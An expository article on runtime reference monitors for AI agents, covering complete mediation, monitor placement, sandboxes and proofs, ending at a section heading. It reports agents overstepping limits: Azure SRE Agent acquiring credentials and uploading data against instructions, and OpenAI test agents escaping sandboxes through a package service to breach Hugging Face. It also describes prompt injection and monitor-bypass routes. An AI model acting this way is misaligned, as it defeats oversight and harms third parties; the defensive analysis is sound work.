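# Reference monitors for AI agents: runtime containment and its link to organisational governance

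## AI agents, actions and the reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that sits between a program and everything the program can affect, and checks each operation against a policy before the operation takes place. The policy is a set of rules that a machine can evaluate. The standard account is James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Researchers now apply the idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out.

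An AI agent that goes wrong may delete a folder or pay the wrong company, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a software runtime for agents, attributes this difference to side effects. In its account, an agent can modify files, run commands and call outside services, so the runtime has to determine whether the agent has authority for an action as well as whether the action is useful.

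### How an agent acts

A language model alone can do none of this. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, describe it as a function from a sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) to a probability distribution over the next token. It has no side effects and keeps no state. Other software has to turn its text into actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) lists what an agent contains besides the model: a system prompt that states the agent's role, a set of tools with plain-language descriptions, and conventional code that passes arguments to the tools and returns their results to the model. This code is often called the harness.

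Take an agent that pays a company's supplier invoices. It has three tools, with which it can read the accounts mailbox, look up a supplier in the company's register, and make a payment from the company's bank account. A paper merchant sends an invoice for €4,200, and a run goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the descriptions of the three tools and the task, which is to deal with new invoices.
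2. The model emits text in an agreed format that names the mail tool. The harness parses the text, fetches the message from the mail server and adds it to what the model has in view.
3. The model emits a request to look up the merchant. The harness returns the register entry, which includes the merchant's bank account.
4. The model emits a request to pay, with payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number. The harness parses it and hands it to a payment service. That service holds the credential that the bank accepts, and the money moves.
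5. The bank's confirmation comes back as text, and the model either asks for another tool or ends the run.

An *action* is one proposed operation with all its parameters, such as the payment in step 4. An *effect* is the change that an executed action makes outside the agent. Until the payment service contacts the bank, the payment is only text that the harness has parsed into a data structure, and stopping it leaves nothing to undo. After that, someone has to ask for the money back.

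The two differ in whether they hold the credential. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a company preprint, bases its design on this difference. It assigns planning, enforcement, effect and record-keeping to separate parts, and only the part that produces effects holds credentials. The completeness of the record then depends only on that condition, because a part without credentials cannot cause an unrecorded effect.

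### The reference monitor of 1972

In the early 1970s, the Air Force protected classified work by running separate computers or by clearing every user to the highest level of secrecy on the machine. Both were expensive. Anderson and his panel looked for a way to share machines that would withstand a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the system. Designers at the time had planned for accidents, and the panel found that commercial systems did not adequately defend against deliberate attack. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), also describes the danger of a "trap door" that a dishonest programmer hides in an application and an accomplice later opens by typing a particular string of characters.

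The proposed defence starts from subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can use the system's resources, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything that a subject can reach: data, programs, devices, other subjects. Anderson depicts the permissions as a matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object, where each cell lists what the subject may do. For the invoice example, part of such a matrix might look like this:

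| Subject | Accounts mailbox | Supplier register | Company bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | read | read | pay |
| Accounts clerk | read, send | read, update | pay |
| Reporting program | none | read | read balance |

The agent may read the register but not update it, so an email that announces new bank details cannot lead the agent to change the account on file. The email can still lead the agent to send a payment to a different account, because the cell that permits payment does not restrict the payee or the amount. A useful policy for this agent has to check the action's parameters.

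A reference monitor enforces a policy that someone else has to write. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that the policy is a parameter of the monitor, so the abstraction does not determine which approvals or what evidence a transaction proposed by an AI system should need. A company could therefore lose money through a badly written rule even if its monitor worked perfectly.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

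- It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamperproof and open to complete testing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and nobody has grounds for certifying the system.

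His example is GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a form of reference monitoring. But programs needed the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. If the supervisor itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely, and several teams had already broken into it. Much the same argument applies to agents, since any component that can reach the bank without passing the check has to be as trustworthy as the check itself.

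Anderson also distinguished the reference monitor, the concept that every reference by a program to data, a device or another program is checked against a list of authorised kinds of reference, from the *reference validation mechanism*, the hardware and software that implement it. Later writers often use "reference monitor" for both, which matters mainly when someone claims to have built one. Certification, in Anderson's account, requires a proof that the model is secure and then a demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the model. *From Intent to Execution Grant*, which specifies when a high-risk AI action may proceed, states that its rules do not establish that an implementation has the properties of a reference monitor.

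The *trusted computing base* comprises the mechanism and every other part whose failure would break the security guarantee. For the invoice agent, it includes the monitor, the operating system underneath it, the place where the company stores the policy, the supplier register (if the policy refers to it) and the payment service with its bank credential. Anderson also assumed, among other things, reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communication lines and working hardware.

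*Agentao* treats the host application and the enforcement mechanism as trusted, but not tool outputs, plugin descriptions or the model's own plans. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, likewise treats the agent as untrusted and the permissions that users grant as trusted. It therefore guarantees only that it enforces those permissions correctly, not that the agent will take the correct action. If the invoice agent has permission to pay registered suppliers up to €5,000, it can still pay the paper merchant €4,200 for paper that never arrived.

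### Deciding and enforcing

Engineers often use separate components to decide whether an action is allowed and to enforce that decision. A *decision point* evaluates the proposed action against the policy and returns permit or deny. An *enforcement point* sits in the path of the action and lets it through only if the decision is permit. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) similarly distinguishes analysing a program's run, which produces a verdict, from enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. It uses the terms of runtime verification, the field that checks programs by observing their runs.

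Suppose the harness checks each payment with a decision point but holds the bank credential itself. The decision is then only advisory, because a bug in the harness can send the money despite a denial. If the payment service holds the credential and refuses every request without a permit, a denied payment does not go through.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) writes the whole operation as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. Let $s_k$ be the facts relevant to the policy before step $k$, let $t_k$ be the tool call that the agent proposes, with its arguments, and let $\Delta$ be a function that gives the state after a call. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would follow:

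$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$$

The monitor then applies a policy function $\Pi$ to the projected state. If $\Pi(s'_{k+1}) = \text{Block}$, the monitor cancels the call, discards the projection so that $s_{k+1} = s_k$, and returns feedback that the agent can use to try something else. Otherwise, the call goes ahead. With a daily limit of €10,000 and €7,000 already paid, the merchant's €4,200 would bring the total to €11,200, so the monitor blocks the payment and the total stays at €7,000. This check depends on $s_k$ and $\Delta$ being correct. If the running total leaves out payments that the clerk made by hand, the monitor could allow a payment that takes the true total over the limit.

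A decision point also needs a default for cases that no rule mentions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder included *default denial*, which they call fail-safe defaults, among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. It means that a subject has no access unless some rule permits it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to detect. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user soon complains, whereas if a designer works from a list of prohibitions and forgets one, the system allows the access and in normal use nobody may ever notice.

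*Least privilege* means that every program and user operates with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Under this principle, the invoice agent cannot have permission to update the register, and its credential should cover one bank account instead of all the company's accounts.

Two of the other principles overlap with the 1972 requirements: economy of mechanism (keep the design small and simple) and complete mediation (check every access to every object). The rest are open design (don't rely on keeping the design secret), separation of privilege (require two keys, as for a safe-deposit box), least common mechanism (keep shared parts to a minimum) and psychological acceptability (make the protection easy to use correctly). Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings rather than absolute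 rules.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples in practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is discouraging for anyone who wants to build a reference monitor, which needs both simplicity and complete mediation.

### What changes when the subject is an agent

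An auditor can read the code of a conventional payment program and list what the program might do. This is not possible for an AI agent, because its model works out the steps during the run, from the request and from whatever it reads along the way. As *Agent-Sentry* observes, nobody therefore knows beforehand the full set of things the agent can do.

This makes least privilege harder to apply. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent can choose among plans that need different resources and disclose different information. To check the merchant's bank account, the invoice agent might read one entry in the register, or it might search the mailbox for earlier invoices, which would expose correspondence with every other supplier. A designer who wants both plans to work must grant both permissions, which gives the agent more authority than any single run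 requires.

Agents also read text from strangers. *Agent-Sentry* therefore classes tools that read mail and attachments as untrusted, and the invoice agent can hardly do its job without them. In a *prompt injection* attack, somebody places instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the system prompt, the user's request and tool results all reach the same model, which, according to Li and colleagues, cannot tell them apart.

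The merchant's attachment might contain an instruction for the agent to use a new bank account. An outsider needs only the address of the accounts mailbox to send such an instruction. A string of input also triggered the 1972 trap door, but only after an accomplice had tampered with the program.

Li and colleagues concluded that a rule in the system prompt, such as "pay only accounts in the register", meets none of the three requirements set for reference monitors in 1972. The model may fail to apply the rule on a given run, later text may cause it to disregard the rule, and no finite set of tests covers everything the model might read.

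The same authors looked in current agents for counterparts to 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and that 65 were missing, most of them protections. The classifications are their own, though they tested 25 of them on three coding agents and had to change only two. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about what is being run. Operating systems assume that a running program may be hostile, whereas agent products treat the model as a cooperative component and by default run its output with the user's full authority. In the matrix above, an agent that runs under the clerk's login has no row of its own and has all the rights in the clerk's row, including the right to update the register.

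*Agentao* falls between these assumptions. It treats the language model as unreliable and open to manipulation but does not assume it is malicious. The choice of assumption makes little difference to the monitor, which refuses a payment to an unregistered account whether the model misread an invoice, obeyed a planted instruction or had aims of its own. The last case is a question of alignment, the match between a model's dispositions and what people intend.

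Actions that no designer foresaw are harder to prevent, because default denial blocks calls to unapproved tools but not unplanned uses of approved ones. For example, bank transfers usually carry a free-text reference, and an agent with permission to pay a supplier one cent could use that field to send the supplier a rival's prices. The monitor can block this only if the policy's author anticipated it and the monitor has access to the field.

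A monitor's position in the system determines what it can check. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) works at the boundary where the agent calls its tools. Its rules refer to model calls, messages between agents and tool calls, whereas classic monitors dealt with machine instructions and system calls. A rule at this boundary can name a payee, an amount or a reference field, but it cannot describe what the tool does after the call has gone through.

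## Complete mediation and where the monitor stands

Even a monitor with a perfect policy gives no protection if the agent can reach the bank by another route. *Complete mediation* means that no effect can occur unless the monitor has first permitted the action that produces it. This is Anderson's second requirement, applied to an agent's effects.

A graph makes the definition exact. Draw a node for each component of the deployment: the model, the harness, every tool and service, and every program that reads what they write. Draw an arrow from $x$ to $y$ if the output of $x$ can change what $y$ does. Let $A$ be the model, $M$ the monitor and $R$ the set of resources that the policy protects, such as the company's bank account. Mediation is complete if two conditions hold:

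1. Every path from $A$ to a member of $R$ passes through $M$, and $M$ forwards only what it has permitted. If someone deleted $M$ from the drawing, no path from $A$ to $R$ would remain.
2. What $M$ examines settles what happens at $R$. Otherwise the agent could obtain a permit for one thing and bring about another, which is why the decision should rest on a single unambiguous form of the action, the *canonical action*.

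The invoice agent's payments are meant to go from the model through the harness, the monitor and the payment service to the bank. Suppose a developer later adds a browser so that the agent can download invoices from suppliers' websites, and installs the browser on a computer where the clerk is still logged in to the bank. The agent can now reach the bank through the browser without passing through the monitor, even though the policy hasn't changed and the monitor still returns the right verdict on every payment that reaches it.

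No policy engine can prevent this, because an engine only returns verdicts on the actions submitted to it and has no control over which components call it. Microsoft makes a similar point in announcing its Agent Control Specification, saying that general-purpose engines such as OPA and Cedar answer authorisation questions reliably but contain no model of an agent's loop, and so don't specify when they should be consulted. Complete mediation is a property of one deployment at one time, so the company has to establish it for its own system, and again whenever someone adds a tool, a login or a network route.

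### Four hard cases

**A general shell tool.** A shell runs whatever command it receives as text. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for diagnosing and repairing faults in cloud systems, has a similarly broad tool that, according to Microsoft, can run anything a person could run with Azure's command-line program. If the invoice agent had a shell, the monitor might check and permit a command to run the script `reconcile.py`. Whether money moves then depends on the contents of the script, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. The monitor is on the path, but it can't determine the effect from the command alone. Lists of forbidden commands help little, because the same operation can be written in too many ways. It is safer to treat the shell, and everything it starts, as part of the agent, and to put the monitor where those programs reach the outside world.

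**Code or data that another program uses later.** Suppose the invoice agent is allowed to save spreadsheets to a shared folder, and each evening the company's banking software uploads any payment file it finds there. The monitor lets the agent save a file at noon, and at six o'clock the banking software, using its own credential, pays the people named in it. The graph includes this path because the file changes what the banking software does. The company can close the path by denying the agent write access to the folder or by sending the evening's payments through the monitor as well.

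**A message that persuades a person.** The agent emails the clerk to say that the paper merchant has changed banks and needs the money today, and the clerk pays. On a strict reading, the graph contains an arrow from the agent to the clerk and another from the clerk to the bank, so mediation is incomplete. The company could apply the same monitor to the clerk's payments, which would stop any payment to an unregistered account. But the clerk is also allowed to update the register, and a persuasive email could lead the clerk to add the new account before paying.

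People can give an agent authority as well as act on its behalf. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft reports an early test in which Azure SRE Agent's temporary credential for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired. The agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for reuse. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, treats human approvers as only partly trusted and excludes manipulation of them from its scope. That seems reasonable, since no software can vet every conversation, but anyone claiming complete mediation should then specify which people are outside the boundary.

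**A sub-agent with its own credentials.** If the invoice agent can send tasks to an unmonitored treasury agent that holds a bank credential, it can move money by sending a message. The treasury agent's payments must therefore pass through a monitor too, and that monitor must be able to identify who made the request. Errico lists this threat as only partly addressed. AARM proposes carrying the original user's request along the chain and limiting what a delegated agent may do, but leaves how to trace actions across separate systems to further research. Microsoft's rule for Azure SRE Agent, which many people in an organisation share, is that the environment may narrow a caller's authority but the agent may never widen it. Under that rule, the treasury agent could do nothing for the invoice agent that the invoice agent could not do alone.

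### Where a monitor can stand

The table follows one payment, for invoice 812, past five possible positions.

| Position | What it can inspect | What it misses | What the company must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | The user's request, the conversation, the payment call and its parameters | Calls that bypass the hooked code | The whole harness and the libraries it loads |
| Gateway for tool protocols | The payment call, its parameters and earlier calls through the gateway | Shell commands, local files, direct network connections | The gateway and the network rules that force traffic through it |
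| Proxy that holds credentials | The destination and operation of the outgoing request | Requests that need no credential or use one from elsewhere | The proxy, its store of credentials and the network rules |
| Operating-system kernel | A process that opens an encrypted connection to the payment service | Payee, amount, invoice number, purpose | The kernel and the machine beneath it |
| Payment service | Payee, account, amount and all other payments it handles | What the agent read, what the user wanted, effects on other systems | The service and its identification of the caller |

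A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as just before a tool call. It has the most information of the five but is also the easiest to bypass, since a library that opens its own connection never triggers it. A gateway is a separate server that the agent contacts instead of the tools. It commonly uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for connecting agents to tools, so it receives each call with named parameters. If the gateway fails, the calls fail too, provided the network offers no other route.

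The advantage of a check in the payment service is that the service receives every request for a payment through it, including those that bypassed the other checks. Microsoft's cloud makes this kind of check for Azure SRE Agent. An administrator can lend the agent permission for an action, but according to Microsoft's documentation, the action still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights in Azure. The final system can also block requests that bypass the gateway. For agents connected to Amazon's cloud, according to Microsoft, a customer can write access rules that distinguish requests made through Amazon's MCP server from direct ones and refuse the direct ones. The weakness is that the company needs such a check in every system the agent can affect, and many of those systems belong to other people.

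AARM, which Errico published in February 2026 as an independent researcher, compares four architectures. Three correspond to rows in the table: a protocol gateway, instrumentation inside the agent's own software, and a kernel monitor. The fourth, vendor integration, is for agents that run on a supplier's servers, where the customer controls neither the network, the code nor the machine. The supplier must consult the customer's policy service before each tool call and wait for the answer, and the customer has to trust that it does so every time. If the supplier doesn't offer this integration, the customer can only put checks on the tools it owns.

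To conform, a system must meet six requirements:

- It intercepts actions before they execute and can block them.
- It keeps a history of the session, including the sensitivity of the data that the agent has read.
- It evaluates each action against both the policy and the user's apparent intent.
- It can allow, deny, modify or defer an action, or ask a person to approve it.
- It produces a signed receipt for each action.
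- It ties each action to the person, service account and agent behind it.

Another three are recommendations: measuring how far an agent has drifted from the original request, exporting data to security tools, and issuing narrow credentials for each operation.

These requirements test the monitor's decisions better than its coverage. To verify interception, a tester writes a rule that denies some action, submits the action and confirms that it does not execute. The invoice agent's monitor would pass this test even with the clerk's browser still logged in to the bank, because the tester submits the action by a route that the monitor covers. AARM also accepts instrumentation inside the agent as sufficient on its own, although it rates that method's resistance to bypass as only medium. A buyer of an "AARM-compliant" product therefore still has to check for routes that bypass the monitor. AARM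 also contradicts itself on failure. Its core requirements forbid any mode that skips policy evaluation when something breaks, but its description of in-agent instrumentation permits such a mode and only recommends against it.

### Meaning and coverage

AARM gives the kernel monitor its highest rating for resistance to bypass but says that it cannot conform alone. The kernel is the part of the operating system that programs must go through to open files, make network connections or start new processes. A monitor there covers the harness, the shell and any script the agent writes, in any language. An agent can avoid it only by breaking the kernel or running its code on another machine. But a network request reaches the kernel as a connection to a numerical address, and encryption usually hides the rest, so the kernel can block a known malicious address but cannot distinguish a payment of €4,200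 from one of €42,000.

The gateway has the opposite problem. It receives "pay invoice 812" with an amount and an account, but only from programs that choose to use it or have no alternative. Matching the kernel monitor's events to reports from the harness might make those events more meaningful. Errico says this correlation would be necessary for any judgement about context, but the reports would come from software that AARM itself classes as untrusted.

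One solution is a *sandbox*, a confined environment such as a virtual machine. A low-level control outside the sandbox allows programs inside to connect only to the gateway, a rule that requires no knowledge of invoices. The gateway then receives every request that leaves and can apply the rules about payees and amounts. In the graph, the sandbox removes arrows so that every remaining path goes through the monitor. The agent can use a shell, install packages and write scripts inside the sandbox, because none of these can reach anything outside except through the gateway.

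Errico recommends a similar layering, with a gateway or in-agent instrumentation as the main control and the kernel monitor as a backstop. The ratings behind this advice are judgements, and AARM reports no experiments on how the layers perform. But the argument for combining the layers doesn't depend on the ratings, because it follows from what each position can inspect.

### Two designs from Microsoft

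The Agent Control Specification is a beta standard, with a working implementation, for when and how an agent's software should consult a policy. Companies build agents with several frameworks, each with its own hooks, so without a shared standard a security team has to write the same rule several times. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, which covers the specification's parent project, describes integrations that attach to the frameworks' existing hooks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents.

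The specification fixes eight points for a check: when the agent starts, when user input arrives, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, when the agent gives its final output, and when it shuts down. At each point, a check goes as follows:

1. The host, meaning the software that runs the agent, supplies a snapshot of the current state. It includes whatever the policy needs to know, such as earlier tool calls, the user's role or any approvals.
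2. The control software puts this into a standard form and adds evidence from other sources, for example a classifier that looks for personal data.
3. The policy engine evaluates the result and returns a verdict: allow, warn, deny or escalate.
4. The host enforces the verdict. If the evaluation breaks down, the specification has rules for failing closed, that is, for refusing the action.

In Microsoft's worked example, an email agent must not write to outsiders. A short configuration file sets one rule to check before each tool call. Hosts written in two programming languages load the same file, and both deny a call that would email an outsider.

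This specifies when to run a check, which a policy engine does not, but it does not guarantee complete mediation, because the host still has to call the check, describe the situation accurately and obey the answer. If a plugin in the invoice agent contacts the bank itself, there is no tool call to trigger the check. If the snapshot omits earlier payments, the daily limit fails just as it does with an incomplete running total. The host is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and for most agents the host includes the harness.

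Microsoft first put Azure SRE Agent's harness in the wrong place, on the same machine as the tools, the credentials and the code that the model wrote. This let the agent in the GitHub episode read the login procedure, with no attacker involved. In another test, also without an attacker, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The network allowed the upload even though the agent's instructions forbade it.

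The redesign runs the harness in a trusted environment and gives each agent a small virtual machine, with its own kernel, for the tools and the model's code. Outgoing connections from that machine are denied by default. When a program inside it needs to log in somewhere, it receives a meaningless token instead of a credential. A proxy outside exchanges the token for a real, short-lived credential, but only for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. The programs can therefore use a credential they never possess, a premise that proofs about monitors often start from. The proxy alone would not have stopped the upload of the screenshot, since the free service required no login, but the ban on outgoing connections does.

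Microsoft also describes a failure that a sandbox and a proxy do not prevent. The agent was once instructed to make five safety checks before releasing a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory. Its credential was valid, and the approval policy did not intercept the path the action took. At present, the agent can read without approval, a person must approve every change, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is still building a component that would let low-risk changes proceed without approval, and is testing another that removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them.

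Microsoft had run the agent in production for a year when it published this account, and it reports that it was still finding gaps. In one, now closed, an action that the controls blocked in one tool was still available through another channel that bypassed the hooks. In another, an MCP server could extend what its tools did after Microsoft had approved the server, and the protocol had no way to detect the change. Microsoft gives no figures for how often its boundaries hold, so the account is better evidence of how mediation fails than of how well the new design works.

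### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The most serious known failure of this kind happened at OpenAI, during tests of how well its models could attack software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes designed to keep them off the internet, but let them fetch software packages from an internal service that had internet access to download them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited flaws in the service to make it send requests to the internet on their behalf. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

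The sandbox blocked the agents' direct route to the internet but left an indirect one through the package service. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. The network controls blocked it, but it then got out through the package service. The direct control worked even against an agent that had broken out of its container, but the boundary did not include the package service, which acted on the agent's requests.

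The same service connected agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart, because any store that one agent can write to and another can read is a path between them. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The messages also affected what agents did. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorised code until another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

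Control over credentials also failed to contain the agents, which found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and used them. A proxy limits only the credentials that a company issues. The invoice agent might find a banking password in an old email, and if it could reach the bank directly, the company's control over its own credential would not stop it.

Monitoring that could not stop an action did not make up for the gap. An internal team saw disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using the package service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July after closing the flaws it knew of, but the agents found another flaw the next day.

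OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards in its public products, so the incident does not show how often an ordinary deployed agent would escape. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's own report, and the earlier events in training were outside their remit. But both accounts agree that agents used the package service in ways OpenAI had not authorised, and the lesson about boundaries depends on little else.

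Having the package service check its own outgoing requests would not have been enough, because the agents took control of the service. The check has to run outside the service, where a compromised service cannot change the rule. OpenAI now says it is building its research systems with several independent controls, on the assumption that any single workload or service may be compromised.

A company with an invoice agent probably has a similar service, perhaps a converter that turns attachments into text and downloads any images they link to. The converter has no bank credential and nobody thinks of it as part of the agent, but it connects to the internet because of documents the agent gives it. It therefore belongs in the drawing, and its connections need their own check.

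## Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach and proving that it works

A monitor is no use if the agent can take control of it, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. Anderson's first requirement, that the mechanism be tamperproof, addresses this danger. His third, that it be small enough to analyse and test completely, is meant to let people verify that it works. Several groups have begun to meet the third requirement with machine-checked proofs, but each proof depends on conditions that the company running the agent has to secure by other means.

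### What the agent must not be able to change

To decide on the paper merchant's invoice, the monitor needs the policy, the supplier register, the day's running total and the date. An agent that can alter any of these can change the verdict without changing the monitor's code.

| Must be out of reach | What the invoice agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Monitor code and settings | Switch off the check on payments |
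| Policy and supplier register | Register a stranger's account |
| Credentials | Pay without asking the monitor |
| Counters | Reset the day's total to zero |
| Clock | Move the date forward and start a new daily limit |
| Records | Erase a payment, or insert an approval that nobody gave |

Write protection is enough for most of these. Credentials also need protection against reading, because a copied password works as well as the original. The running total has to change whenever the agent pays somebody, so it can't be read-only, but only the monitor should update it.

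Li and colleagues tested three current command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that they could reach several of these things. All three ran the same model in containers without an internet connection.

- With permission prompts switched off, every agent could edit its own settings file. The tests did not establish whether the program then adopts the change.
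- Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite the transcript of their own session. When a session resumed, all three programs loaded a forged entry as a message from the user.
- All three accepted a false time that a tool returned, in 15 runs out of 15. A false date in a note misled none of them in 30 runs, because they checked the system clock.
- Any process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, and programs often keep secret keys there. When asked to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in five runs out of five and Claude Code's in four. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time, but that was the model's choice, and the program would not have stopped it.

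Most of these results come from five to fifteen runs, which is too few to estimate a rate, but one successful edit is enough to show that nothing prevented it.

For the invoice agent, a writable transcript could be the most serious weakness. If the monitor checked it for the clerk's approval, the agent could forge that approval. Few systems guard against this. Of the approaches *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed, only two kept tamper-evident records or had cryptographic protection.

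### Why a prompt cannot be tamperproof

A rule in the system prompt, such as "pay only accounts in the register", is not tamperproof even if the agent cannot edit the file that stores the prompt, because other text that the model reads can override the rule. For example, someone can write on an invoice that head office has already approved a new account.

Li and colleagues applied Anderson's requirements to eleven kinds of defence. Four of them act through the model's input: rules in the system prompt, markers around untrusted text, and two methods that train the model to rank or separate instructions by their source. They rated none of the four as tamperproof or verifiable. They gave the two training methods partial credit for being hard to bypass, although in the paper's text they treat every defence of this sort as failing all three requirements.

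The other seven defences, which include hooks, sandboxes and policy engines, act outside the model, and all met the criteria for resisting bypass and tampering. These ratings apply to each defence as designed, and an installation can fall short of them. A hook is tamperproof only if the agent can't edit the file that configures it, and the tests of settings files show that this can't be assumed. A monitor that is itself a language model still has to read text that the agent wrote, so running outside the agent isn't enough to make it reliable.

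### A separate machine for the monitor

If the monitor and the agent share an operating system, an agent that takes over that system also takes over the monitor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent will take over its operating system. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and the policy, credentials and audit log in another. Confidential computing, a feature of some processors, protects each machine's private memory from the other machine and from the host computer's operating system.

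The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. It has one device for connections and one for files, and the monitor's machine operates both. An agent that gains complete control of its machine can therefore send any request, but only to the monitor. The credentials stay with the monitor, which uses them only for requests that the policy allows.

In tests on a development board that approximates the intended hardware, file operations and short messages slowed by less than 15%, while network bandwidth fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect little effect on typical agent tasks. For example, an invoice agent that sends a few short messages an hour would be barely affected.

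The hardware protects memory but not disks. Somebody who controlled the host could restore yesterday's copy of the file that holds the running total, which would give the invoice agent another €10,000 to spend. The company therefore has to protect stored data separately. The design also does not cover physical attacks, denial of service or misuse of permitted remote services. Some hidden channels remain too, because an agent working with a malicious host could encode data in the timing of its requests.

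The design still relies on the processor, its firmware and everything in the monitor's machine, including a whole operating-system kernel. The agent can't alter that software directly, but it can repeatedly send the monitor malformed requests, and one bug in how the monitor handles them might let the agent in. Isolation therefore doesn't show that the monitor's code is correct.

### Proving that a monitor enforces its policy

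Li and colleagues gave sandboxes full marks for verifiability as well, but they graded whether someone can check the policy in advance, while Anderson asked about the mechanism. A sandbox usually depends on an operating-system kernel far too large to analyse completely. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let attackers gain higher privileges than they should have had. The flaw was nearly a decade old when researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

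The company needs one proof that the monitor enforces whatever policy the monitor is given, and a separate proof that the policy's rules exclude the outcomes the company wants to avoid.

Moon and Varshney prove that the software around a language model enforces a policy. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks mathematical claims about a program before it runs.

**The model can return anything.** In the Dafny proof, the model is a procedure with a return type and no body. The proof can assume only the type of the return value, so it has to hold for every value of that type and does not depend on the model's alignment. Verification researchers call this treatment of the return value *havoc*. The invoice agent's action type would have three variants: read a message, look up a supplier, and pay, which has a payee, account, amount, currency and invoice number. A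 request to pay €9 million to a stranger is a valid value of this type, so the proof has to cover it.

**The policy applies to boundary events.** A boundary event is what the software emits to the outside world in response to an action, such as a payment request to the bank. A refusal also counts as an event, but it has no effect. The policy is a condition $\Pi(s, a, e, s')$ on the state $s$ before the step, the action $a$, the event $e$ and the state $s'$ afterwards. It constrains only what the software does in response to the model's requests, so the model can request a forbidden payment any number of times without violating it.

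**Two descriptions must correspond.** One is an abstract model $M$, simple enough to reason about. For the invoice agent, it might keep a single number, the total paid today. When it receives a request to pay, it emits a payment and adds the amount if the account is in the register and the new total is at most €10,000. Otherwise it emits a refusal. The other description is the implementation $I$, which does the same job with real data structures, perhaps a list of payments. The two states correspond when the abstract total equals the sum of the list. The proof has to establish three conditions:

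- R1: The initial states correspond. The total is zero and the list is empty.
- R2: Suppose the states correspond and the implementation takes a step on action $a$. Then the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, and the new states correspond again.
- R3: If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy $\Pi_M$, the matching step of the implementation satisfies the real policy $\Pi_I$.

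The soundness theorem also assumes that the abstract model satisfies $\Pi_M$ at every step for every possible sequence of actions. If this assumption and the three conditions hold, every run of the implementation satisfies $\Pi_I$ at every step, whatever the AI model returns.

The proof is by induction on the steps of an arbitrary run of the implementation. By R1, the abstract model starts in a state that corresponds to the implementation's. By R2, each implementation step has a matching abstract step that leaves the two states in correspondence. The abstract model therefore has a run with exactly the same actions. The premise covers all sequences of actions, so this abstract run is safe at every step, and by R3 the implementation run is too.

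If a programmer decides to leave payments under €100 off the list, the abstract total will exceed the sum of the list after the first small payment. The states no longer correspond, so R2 fails and Dafny rejects the proof. Testing might miss this error if nobody thought to try many small payments in a row.

### What the theorem takes for granted

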